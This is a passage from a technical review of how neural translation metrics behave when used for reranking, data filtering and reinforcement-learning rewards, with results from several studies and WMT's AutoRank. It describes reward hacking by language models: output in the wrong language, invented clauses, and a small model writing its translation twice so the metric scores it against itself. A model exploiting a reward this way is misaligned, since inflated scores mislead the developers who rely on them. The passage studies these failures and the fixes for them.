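| Tuned reranking | −1.8 | +0.05 | +0.5 | −1.4 | +0.11 | +6.2 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | −1.8 | +0.06 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.14 | +7.0 |

COMET rose and BLEU fell in all eight comparisons, but the MQM score rose in only four. Translations can therefore improve even when BLEU falls. For English–Russian, tuned reranking lowered BLEU by 1.4 points but produced significantly better translations. However, the largest BLEU losses in both language pairs coincided with the worst human evaluation results. Reranking by COMET-QE alone increased critical errors in the Russian translations from 49 to 80.

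A separate group of annotators rated translations, including the output of two smaller models, from 1 to 5. Reranking by COMET-QE lowered the average rating on all four test sets, though by only 0.01 on one, while COMET scores rose on all four. COMET-QE is an old metric, and the result may not hold for its successors. It does show that quality can fall while scores rise, even scores from a related metric that uses the human reference.

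### Stronger models leave less to gain

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran a larger test with a stronger translation model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 candidates per segment, selected among them with 17 different metrics, and collected MQM ratings for part of the output in six language pairs. The same person rated all translations of a given source text, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison.

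Selecting translations with CometKiwi-XXL, the largest reference-free metric in the study, raised xCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 86.6 on average over 14 language pairs and improved MetricX from 1.58 to 1.43. COMET-22 did not change, and chrF fell from 57.2 to 51.7. The human ratings below, where lower is better, are for the two language pairs in which raters also saw the translations selected with CometKiwi-XXL.

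| Texts | Greedy decoding | CometKiwi-XXL | MetricX, no reference | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.74 | 3.28 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 4.07 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.83 | 2.60 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 4.16 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.62 | 2.71 | 2.06 |
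| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 1.58 |

Translations selected with CometKiwi-XXL were rated worse than those from greedy decoding on all seven kinds of text. Only the difference on social media was statistically significant by itself, but if selection had no effect, all seven differences would be in the same direction only about once in 64 trials. Here the outside metrics changed in the opposite direction from the ratings.

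Kovacs and colleagues had human raters assess translations selected with each of eight single metrics. None of the metrics generally improved on greedy decoding, and four were significantly worse in at least one language pair. In most language pairs, the selected translations had more errors of meaning than the greedy ones. In one Chinese example, a seller says that a late parcel hasn't gone out yet and can be sent in the afternoon. Selection with MetricX produced fluent English in which the seller says the item isn't in stock. The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy, yet MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both scored this translation above the greedy one.

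CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 scored it lower, which illustrates why combining metrics can help. The last column of the table shows the results of choosing the translation with the best average rank across all metrics, including lexical ones, whose licences allow commercial use. This was the best method overall across the six language pairs and significantly better than greedy decoding. Averaging helps because errors that the metrics don't share partly cancel. In the earlier best-of-20 calculation, choosing by the average of metrics A and B would raise the true gain from 0.93 to 1.04 points, even if their errors correlate at 0.5.

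These findings contradict the earlier human studies, in which MBR decoding with a single metric helped. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because translation models have changed. Past gains may have come mostly from better fluency and style, and a modern language model is fluent without any selection. Their greedy translations had better ratings than the human references in all six language pairs. With so little left to improve, the metric's errors can outweigh its benefits. They also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the result and found no clear effect. Their study used one translation model and one rater per translation, so it can't show how general the result is.

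### Up to 1,024 candidates chosen by CometKiwi

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a reference-free metric in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used the 2022 CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 candidates from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, then scored the chosen translations with other metrics, all of which used human references. The table shows English–Chinese results for the smallest and largest models.

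| Model | Candidates | BLEU | chrF++ | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 3.50 | 70.9 |
| 3B | 8 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 2.84 | 74.7 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 2.58 | 77.7 |
| 72B | 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 2.53 | 77.3 |
| 72B | 8 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 2.27 | 79.5 |
| 72B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 2.14 | 80.9 |

Averaged across six language pairs with plenty of training data, scores on the neural metrics kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 1,024. Scores on BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

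Choosing among eight candidates gave the 72B model 60% of the xCOMET improvement it got from choosing among 1,024. If scores and quality followed the normal distributions used in the best-of-20 calculation, that figure would be only about 44%. A likely reason for the difference is that random sampling sometimes produces a very poor translation, and a few alternatives are enough to avoid it.

Four bilingual annotators then rated English–Japanese translations with ESA, using 50 segments for each model size.

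| Model | One random candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Selection by CometKiwi clearly improved these translations, which suggests that optimising a reference-free metric can improve quality as well as inflate scores. The gains were smaller for the two largest models, perhaps because better models leave less to correct.

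The apparent conflict with Kovacs and colleagues may arise partly because their baseline was greedy decoding, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one random candidate. Greedy decoding could have provided some of the gain in the Japanese ratings without extra computation, but it is impossible to tell how much without human ratings of greedy translations. Averages over fifty segments are also noisy, as suggested by the 7B model starting slightly below the 3B model. And since the annotators saw only the two extremes, their ratings don't show whether quality peaked at 16 candidates, at 200 or not at all.

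Human ratings fell between the neural and lexical metrics. On English–Chinese, the best of 1,024 candidates from the 3B model beat a single candidate from the 72B model on xCOMET, 77.7 to 77.3, but trailed by nine BLEU points. In the human ratings for Japanese, the 3B model stayed seven points behind, so its xCOMET score was probably too high. The 7B model's best of 1,024 did overtake a single candidate from the 14B model, although smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU or chrF++. For these languages, the slight decline in lexical scores looks more like a change of wording than a loss of quality.

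For English–Icelandic, by contrast, BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially with more candidates for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose steadily. The smaller models wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes slipped into Chinese, and CometKiwi gave the Chinese text high scores. For one sentence about prison oversight, with only one candidate, the output was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30. The best of 256 candidates contained a long passage in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

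This is the wrong-language fault from the challenge sets. Like the rare oddity in the best-of-20 example, it does more damage as the number of candidates grows. The neural evaluation metrics missed the problem even with an Icelandic reference, whereas the lexical metrics detected it. A language identifier like the one Kanojia and colleagues used for their pseudo-references would reject such candidates, but not the fluent English sentence about the item being out of stock.

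## Experiments that train on metric scores

Reranking and MBR decoding don't change the translation model, so a developer who switches them off gets the old translations back. Training on metric scores changes the model's weights, so what the model learns from the metric affects everything it translates afterwards. A metric used only to filter training data influences the model far less than one used repeatedly to score the model's own translations and reward the best.

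### Filtering the training data

Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of filtering training data by metric score on Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model. They drew 80,000 examples at random from a public pool of 10 million translation examples. For each of three metrics, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, all run without references, they also selected the 80,000 examples that scored highest. The four sets overlapped very little. They trained one model on each set and scored all four models on the WMT23 English–Chinese test set.

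| Training data | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET, no reference | MetricX, no reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| Top by CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| Top by xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| Top by MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

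Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on data it had selected, so there is some interference, but it appears to be small. Filtering by CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score by 5.20 points, and filtering by MetricX, without using CometKiwi, still raised it by 4.29. Filtering by CometKiwi also improved every other metric, including chrF and BLEU, in all the language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested. Most of that gain is probably real, since random samples of web data contain many bad translations. The results don't show which filter is best, because the ranking depends on the metric used and there were no human ratings.

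The selection kept only one example in 125, so the small distortion needs an explanation. One likely reason is that the filter can only choose among existing texts, and hardly any of their writers were trying to score well on a metric. Another is that the model can learn only the patterns that high-scoring translations share, not errors that happened to raise a single sentence's score.

### Preference pairs marked by a metric

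Preference training uses the model's own outputs, or other systems', in pairs. Each pair has the same source text $x$, a chosen translation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which comes from chatbot training, normally relies on people to make the choice. It minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

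where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the model before training, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen translation gains probability relative to the rejected one. Developers of translation systems let a metric make the choice.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) published an early study of the side effects, *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* They trained ALMA-13B, a language model adapted for translation, with a variant of DPO. Each source sentence had three candidate translations, by a human, GPT-4 and ALMA itself. They used the candidate with the highest reference-free xCOMET score as the chosen translation and the one with the lowest as the rejected translation. The table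 gives average scores for translation out of English.

| Training | xCOMET, no reference | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Imitating the chosen translations only | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| Preference pairs, all three candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Preference pairs, human translation left out | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |

With all three candidates, both neural metrics rose and chrF fell by 1.80, the pattern familiar from MBR decoding. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the human translations but still used xCOMET to choose among the remaining candidates, chrF rose by 1.18 and the CometKiwi gain shrank by two thirds. The earlier fall in chrF may therefore not mean that the model had started to exploit xCOMET.

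Another of their experiments suggests that the training method has trouble with pairs of human and machine translations in general. When they used chrF to choose the preferred translation, the human one always won because it was also the reference. Training on these pairs should have raised chrF, but for translation into English, chrF fell from 58.53 to 45.32. Without the human translations, it rose to 60.63. A drop in a lexical metric after preference training can therefore come from the choice of candidates, so it isn't proof of reward hacking. They also found that candidates sampled from the model alone worked about as well as candidates from several systems, and that the metrics then agreed better.

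Direct Quality Optimization (DQO), presented at WMT25, takes all its candidates from the model being trained. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, applied it to a 500-million-parameter model that translates from English into 30 languages. In each round, they took 8,000 English sentences, assigned each to one of five target languages, and generated 65 translations of it. They used the translation with the highest CometKiwi score as the chosen one, and randomly picked the rejected one from those that scored at least 0.005 lower. They then trained the model on these pairs and used the updated model to generate candidates for the next round, running five rounds in all.

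| Test set of general texts | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 languages, before | 0.7614 | 0.8741 | 0.8387 | 34.19 |
| All 30 languages, after | 0.7790 | 0.8873 | 0.8508 | 35.31 |
| 25 languages not used in training, before | 0.7691 | 0.8805 | 0.8410 | 34.13 |
| 25 languages not used in training, after | 0.7872 | 0.8935 | 0.8529 | 35.30 |

In this experiment, BLEU rose along with the neural metrics in every language except Hindi. The 25 languages in which CometKiwi never scored an output gained 1.17 BLEU points, compared with 0.84 for the five in which it did. If the model had mainly learned CometKiwi's quirks in German or Russian, one would expect the five to gain more. The model could still have learned to exploit a flaw that CometKiwi has in all languages, and carried this over to the other 25.

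The CometKiwi gain of 0.012 is only a quarter of the gap that the WMT25 organisers found was needed for a good chance of a difference in human ratings. The gain alone is therefore weak evidence of better translations, but Uhlig and colleagues also had people check the translations with MQM, and these annotators found fewer errors after training. Training on even a mediocre metric can stop a model from omitting half a sentence, and this model had plenty of errors to correct. Much of the data for such models comes from the web, and Uhlig and colleagues cite an audit in which 15% of the translation pairs in one large web collection and 32% in another did not match in meaning.

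The 0.005 margin is meant to keep metric noise out of the pairs. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) describes a stricter filter that keeps a pair only if its CometKiwi scores differ by more than 0.05. Such a margin helps against small random errors but not against large, systematic ones. For example, the Chinese text that CometKiwi preferred to garbled Icelandic in the reranking experiments would easily pass either threshold.

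### Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model translates, a program scores the result, and training raises the probability of translations that scored well. Most of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model translates the same sentence several times. If the translations get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of translation $i$ is

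$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Since the formula divides by the standard deviation, the size of the differences between rewards hardly matters. Two translations with rewards of 0.800 and 0.801 get advantages of −1 and 1, as do two with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. When all translations in a group are about equally good, the metric's error determines which of them become more likely.

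In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what can go wrong. They wanted to improve translation for languages with little or no translated text, which rules out rewards that need references. They trained a model on 254,000 monolingual sentences covering 1,016 language directions. The model produced eight translations of each sentence. The reward was the negated score from the reference-free version of MetricX-24, so it ran from −25 for a terrible translation to 0 for a perfect one.

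After training with this reward alone, LLaMAX3-8B, a language model adapted to translate among some 100 languages, produced 92.43% of its translations in the wrong language, up from 7.67%. Its score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits all languages into word pieces in the same way, fell from 15.73 to 1.47. The training included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but this didn't prevent the decline.

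Liu and colleagues print several outputs that scored highly as Chinese translations of an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee.

| Output | MetricX (−25 to 0) | xCOMET (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Korean | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |

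(The xCOMET score for the paraphrase appears in the study as −99.19, but xCOMET has no negative scores, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.) MetricX gave all four nearly perfect scores, and xCOMET gave its highest scores to the two that contain no Chinese. In another example, a Portuguese translation scored −1.85 although the model should have written Spanish.

Challenge sets had already revealed these faults in related metrics, but the frequency is new. A test with constructed sentences can show that a metric accepts text in the wrong language, but not that a model trained on the metric will write in the wrong language nine times out of ten. Training produced this behaviour because the metric rewards it on almost every sentence, and a model learns to exploit a flaw only if the reward is consistent.

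### A translation that supplies its own reference

Writing the translation twice exploits the design of hybrid metrics such as MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which take all their texts as one joined sequence, whether or not a reference is included. In the gymnastics example, the model wrote its translation, then a label meaning "Chinese translation:", and then the same translation again. Liu and colleagues think that the network treats the second copy as the reference and so compares the translation with itself, which gives a perfect match.

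By the end of their preliminary experiment with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, every output showed this behaviour. The 8-billion-parameter models did not develop it. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues report no test that isolates it, such as training the same model on a metric that never receives references. They describe joining the source and the translation with only a space. If they left out the labels that MetricX-24 normally receives, the metric would have been even more likely to treat the second copy as a reference.

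A reference-free metric like CometKiwi does not use a reference when scoring, so this trick should not work on it. Hybrid metrics can use references when they exist, which is otherwise an advantage but gives a model in training something else to exploit.

### Repairing the reward

Liu and colleagues' repair, which they call WALAR, adds two checks to the metric. A language identifier determines which language the translation is in. If it is the wrong one, the reward is −25, whatever MetricX says. Otherwise the reward is

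$$r = r_{\text{qe}} + 20\, r_{\text{wa}},$$

where $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score and $r_{\text{wa}}$ measures how well the words of the two texts correspond. To compute it, a program represents each word in context as a vector and pairs up source words and translated words whose vectors are similar. If the source has $m$ words, the translation $n$ words, and $a$ pairs match, then precision is $P = a/n$, recall is $R = a/m$, and

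$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Added material lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. An invented example with a ten-word source shows how the parts work together.

| Translation | Words | Matched | MetricX score | Word alignment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.90 | 15.0 |
| With invented material | 20 | 9 | −2.0 | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| Faithful, but in the wrong language | 10 | 9 | −1.5 | 0.90 | −25.0 |

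MetricX alone would rank the three in the opposite order. Word alignment can't replace the language check, because a Portuguese translation can align with the source just as well as a Spanish one.

A model can also exploit word alignment by leaving some words untranslated, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The ordinary language identifier had difficulty with such mixed texts, so Liu and colleagues added a program that finds passages in another language and masks them before the alignment is computed.

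LLaMAX3-8B was trained with each version of the reward. The scores below are averages for translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili, into about a hundred others. xCOMET was given a human reference here, and translations in the wrong language got its lowest score.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
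| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |
| (Human reference) | | | | 62 |

The collapse in the second row would alarm anyone who looked at the output. The third row is more worrying because the problem can't be seen in the neural score. With the language check in place, xCOMET rose by 5.11 points, even with a reference and the penalty for wrong languages. A developer relying on xCOMET would choose this model over the one with the full reward, but this model's spBLEU score was 3.35 points below that of the untrained model.

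Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU score to invented material, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's outputs were slightly longer and scored higher on spBLEU. The untrained model may have produced a few runaway outputs, while the trained model added a little to many sentences, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this. Word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its level before training, but lowered xCOMET by 0.59 points.

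The factor of 20 was itself the result of a search.

| Weight of word alignment | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

The MetricX score was best with the weight set to zero, but Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU, partly because they expected the neural scores to be inflated. At a weight of 25, scores on all three metrics got worse, and spBLEU dropped sharply. One possible reason is that the model had begun to exploit the alignment score as well.

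A high weight on the alignment score could also encourage literal translation, since a free translation has fewer matching words. A drop of 0.25 in the alignment score lowers the reward by 5 points, as much as a major error on the MQM scale. The Spanish sentence about a name that "does not play a bell" would score well on this part of the reward, and so might many idioms translated word for word. spBLEU averaged over a whole test set would probably not reveal this.

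### How much of WALAR's gain is real

MetricX was both the main part of the reward and one of the evaluation metrics. It received a reference in the evaluation, but the network was the same, so the rise in its score from −7.42 to −5.40 is weak evidence that the translations improved. The language identifier was also used in both the reward and the evaluation. The averages for four models over all 1,414 language directions in the evaluation give a better idea of the gain.

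| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| The same, trained to imitate its best translations | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 24.32 | 71.24 | −4.84 |

For the second row, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and trained the model to imitate it. This method optimises the same reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does. It achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain on spBLEU but only 36% of its gain on xCOMET and on MetricX, so the stronger optimisation improved mostly the neural scores. Some of that improvement may be better translation that spBLEU can't detect, but score inflation would produce the same pattern.

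The comparison with NLLB-200, an older and smaller model built only for translation, supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning closed the whole xCOMET gap between LLaMAX3-8B and NLLB-200, but less than a third of the spBLEU gap. Language models tend to word their translations more freely, so part of the remaining spBLEU gap may be harmless.

Two checks did not depend on MetricX. With Gemini 3 Flash as a judge with access to the reference, LLaMAX3-8B's average score rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training, in random order, for two language directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, with 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 10%, with 39% ties. Both checks show that the model improved. Nobody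 rated the version without word alignment or the one trained by imitation, so the human ratings can't show what the repair added or how much of the additional xCOMET gain was real.

The gains also depended on the starting model. Training with the full reward raised spBLEU by 2.22 points for LLaMAX3-8B, 0.96 for TranslateGemma-4B and 0.50 for Qwen3-8B.

### Copied text as a reward and as a test case

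Liu and colleagues also report that models trained on these metrics can end up repeating the source, and that a metric gives a repeated source a perfect score. But in the WMT25 copying test, CometKiwi-XL scored untranslated source text far below the human reference. The two findings are compatible because they concern different metrics.

Some of MetricX-24's training examples contain a translation and a reference but no source, and in these examples two identical texts are a perfect match. When a system copies the source instead of translating it, the metric also receives two identical texts and may treat them as a perfect match too. CometKiwi's last phase of training used only sources and translations, where identical texts mean that the source was left untranslated. This difference in training is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require running both metrics on the same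 copied texts.

The procedures also differ. The WMT25 organisers averaged scores over texts they had put together themselves, whereas training samples many kinds of output in hundreds of language directions and reinforces outputs that score well. Liu and colleagues saw the copying only in certain directions. A metric can penalise copying on average and still reward it in a few languages that it represents poorly.

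### Rewards that use a reference

All of this can also happen with metrics that use a reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, which Pombal and colleagues cite, Yan and colleagues obtained absurd translations by maximising BLEURT, a reference-based metric. The universal translations of the title are texts that score well whatever the source and reference are, so a model that has found one can output it for every input.

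A reference does not protect against such a text. The BLEURT finding is fairly old, and its successors have more training data and larger networks, but the MetricX experiments show that the same kind of failure was still possible in 2026.

### Retraining the reward

A fixed reward becomes less reliable as the translation model's outputs move away from the texts the reward was trained on. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, observed this at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, when they trained a model to translate colloquial subtitles into English. Their reward was a large network they had trained themselves, rather than a standard metric. It learned to distinguish strong translations, written by GPT-4o, from weak ones, written by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The network needed only the source and the translation, and it picked the strong one 99.5% of the time.

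This accuracy was misleading. During reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising while the model began to insert content that was not in the subtitles. Judged by GPT-4o, the model first gained on the strong translations and then fell behind again. The reward network had learned to detect the original model's faults, and it no longer detected them once training had changed them. A model that only imitated the GPT-4o translations did better.

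In RIVAL, training alternates between the reward network and the translation model. After each round, the current model translates the texts again, and the network learns to distinguish these new translations from the stronger system's. The network also trains on some translations from earlier rounds, so that old faults don't start earning high rewards again. Gao and colleagues analysed this kind of retraining with fresh labels for chatbots, but in RIVAL the labels come from the rule that the stronger system is better, not from judges.

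GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitle translations was 3.13 before training and 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after the three rounds. Imitation alone reached 3.46. The CometKiwi score rose in every round, even the last, when GPT-4o's rating fell. CometKiwi was not part of the reward, so even an outside metric's score can keep rising after training starts to do harm. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge, because the model was learning to match GPT-4o's own translations.

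For news translation, Li and colleagues added another fix. They also trained the reward network to predict a translation's BLEU score, so that it could reward similarity to a reference without having one.

| | BLEU, without the addition | CometKiwi, without | BLEU, with the addition | CometKiwi, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
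| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

The two metrics diverged after the first round when predicted BLEU was left out, but both kept rising when it was included. Predicted BLEU evidently steadied the training, but it also made BLEU an interfering metric. The gain of eight BLEU points is weaker evidence of improvement because the model was rewarded for high BLEU, which leaves CometKiwi as the only independent check in the table. Training on Chinese and English also harmed other languages. English–German BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 with the full method, and imitation alone lowered it further.

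### Averaging two metrics

A simpler fix is to reward the average of two metrics that make different mistakes. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, averaged the CometKiwi score with a LaBSE score. LaBSE is a network that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and its score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation. The two scores correlated at only 0.53 on about 5,000 translations, so each added some information.

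Used alone, LaBSE scores copied source text too highly, a weakness that *ACES* predicts for metrics that compare vectors. CometKiwi should penalise such copies, while LaBSE should penalise fluent text with the wrong meaning. Neither metric takes the target language as input, so the combination does not guard against good translations into the wrong language.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues saw no such collapse in their main experiment, in which they trained two sizes of NLLB-200 on about 1,000 English sentences for 13 target languages. They froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones, which limits how far the model can drift. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference. chrF++, which was not part of the reward, rose for all 13 languages at both model sizes.

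Most of these gains were modest, and people could not reliably notice them. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations from the smaller model in each of four languages.

| Target language | chrF++ gain | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | Trained model 68%, original 8% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Turkish | +0.91 | Not distinguishable from chance |
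| Polish | +0.41 | Not distinguishable from chance |

Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a small improvement in the last three. Traditional Chinese is a special case because the original model tended to confuse it with Simplified Chinese, and correcting the script is an obvious improvement. The ratings give no sign that training made these translations worse.

For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 on chrF++ and lost 0.006 on COMET-22. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but changes this small could equally be noise. Training failed more clearly on Tibetan. The smaller model gained 3.01 chrF++ points at its best, but in a longer run its score fell below 2, which means the output was almost complete nonsense. The collapse happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for translations of the same sentence. Late in training, those rewards were nearly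 equal, so the standard deviation approached zero and negligible differences led to large changes in the weights. The fault lay in the training method, not the metric. Stopping at the best point avoids the collapse, but finding that point requires a held-out test set with references, which languages like Tibetan often lack.

Testing the reward beforehand did not reliably predict where it would work. The researchers gave it six translations of graded quality for each of 50 sentences per language and checked whether it ranked them correctly. It did best on Arabic, with a correlation of 0.96, yet the smaller model gained only 0.10 points there. They suggest that CometKiwi can't score Arabic word forms reliably, but that is hard to reconcile with such a high correlation. Their suggestion that the model's Arabic was already good is more convincing. During training, the reward has to rank several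 decent translations from the same model, which is harder than telling six graded ones apart.

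## What open competitions show

The experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, usually in one or two translation models. The yearly WMT translation competition is less controlled but closer to practice. Dozens of teams, many of which use metrics to build their systems, translate the same unseen texts. In 2024 and 2025 the organisers first ranked the systems with automatic metrics, and professional annotators then rated the same outputs. If optimising against metrics inflates scores, optimised systems should tend to rank higher in the automatic list than in the human one.

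### How AutoRank combines five metrics

AutoRank is WMT's method of combining several metrics into one ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* describes the 2025 version, which uses three families of metrics for most language pairs. Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score each paragraph using the GEMBA-ESA prompt, without a reference. The trained metrics are MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which use the human reference, and CometKiwi-XL, which doesn't.

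Their scales differ, so a program rescales each metric before averaging. If system $s$ has an average score of $x_s$ on a metric, its rescaled score is

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}},$$

where $Q_{100}$ is the highest score of any system and $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. The program averages the five values with equal weight and stretches the result so that the best of $N$ systems gets 1 and the worst gets $N$.

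The published scores for English–Egyptian Arabic are enough to redo this calculation. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model.

| Metric | Median of 37 systems | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rescaled | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.80 | 0.552 | 0.00 |
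| MetricX-24 (0 is best) | −8.5 | −5.7 | 0.67 | −7.6 | 0.21 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.84 | 0.267 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 64.1 | 75.0 | 0.38 | 84.5 | 0.72 |
| Command A as judge | 67.7 | 76.3 | 0.40 | 79.5 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | | 0.32 |

The lowest system averages −1.68, so Gemini's AutoRank comes to

$$1 + 36 \times \frac{0.62 - 0.32}{0.62 + 1.68} = 5.7,$$

which matches the published 5.6 apart from rounding. Seven systems rank above it, with Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Both LLM judges preferred Gemini, but the three trained metrics preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT by a wide margin and make up three fifths of the average. If only the two judges had counted, Shy-hunyuan-MT would have come eighth. (Two of the seven systems ahead of it would then have been GPT-4.1 and Command A, each partly graded by itself.)

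Averaging protects against the errors of a single metric, as in the reranking study by Kovacs and colleagues, but an error shared by all three trained metrics keeps 60% of its size. Rescaling limits the effect of such an error somewhat, because the top system's own score sets the upper end of the scale, so it can never get more than 1, however far ahead it is. But each further rise in the top score pushes every other above-average system closer to 0.

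The organisers warn that systems optimised against a metric may have inflated scores, and that averaging several metrics is only a partial remedy because trained metrics often correlate with one another.

### Which systems people rated

In 2025 AutoRank also helped decide which systems people evaluated. WMT could not afford to have people rate every entry, so it usually chose 18 systems per language pair. It started with the eight highest-scoring "constrained" systems, those with at most 20 billion parameters, public training data and models, and openly released weights. It then added the highest-scoring remaining systems of any kind until the list was full. AutoRank was the official result for the systems that were not chosen.

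This makes the competition a one-sided test of metrics. Annotators can correct AutoRank's mistake when it overrates a system, but they don't rate the systems it underrates badly enough to exclude. For English–Egyptian Arabic, annotators rated Command R7B, which benefited from the places reserved for constrained systems, but not Llama 4 Maverick, although both LLM judges gave Llama the higher score.

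### Tower-v2 at WMT24

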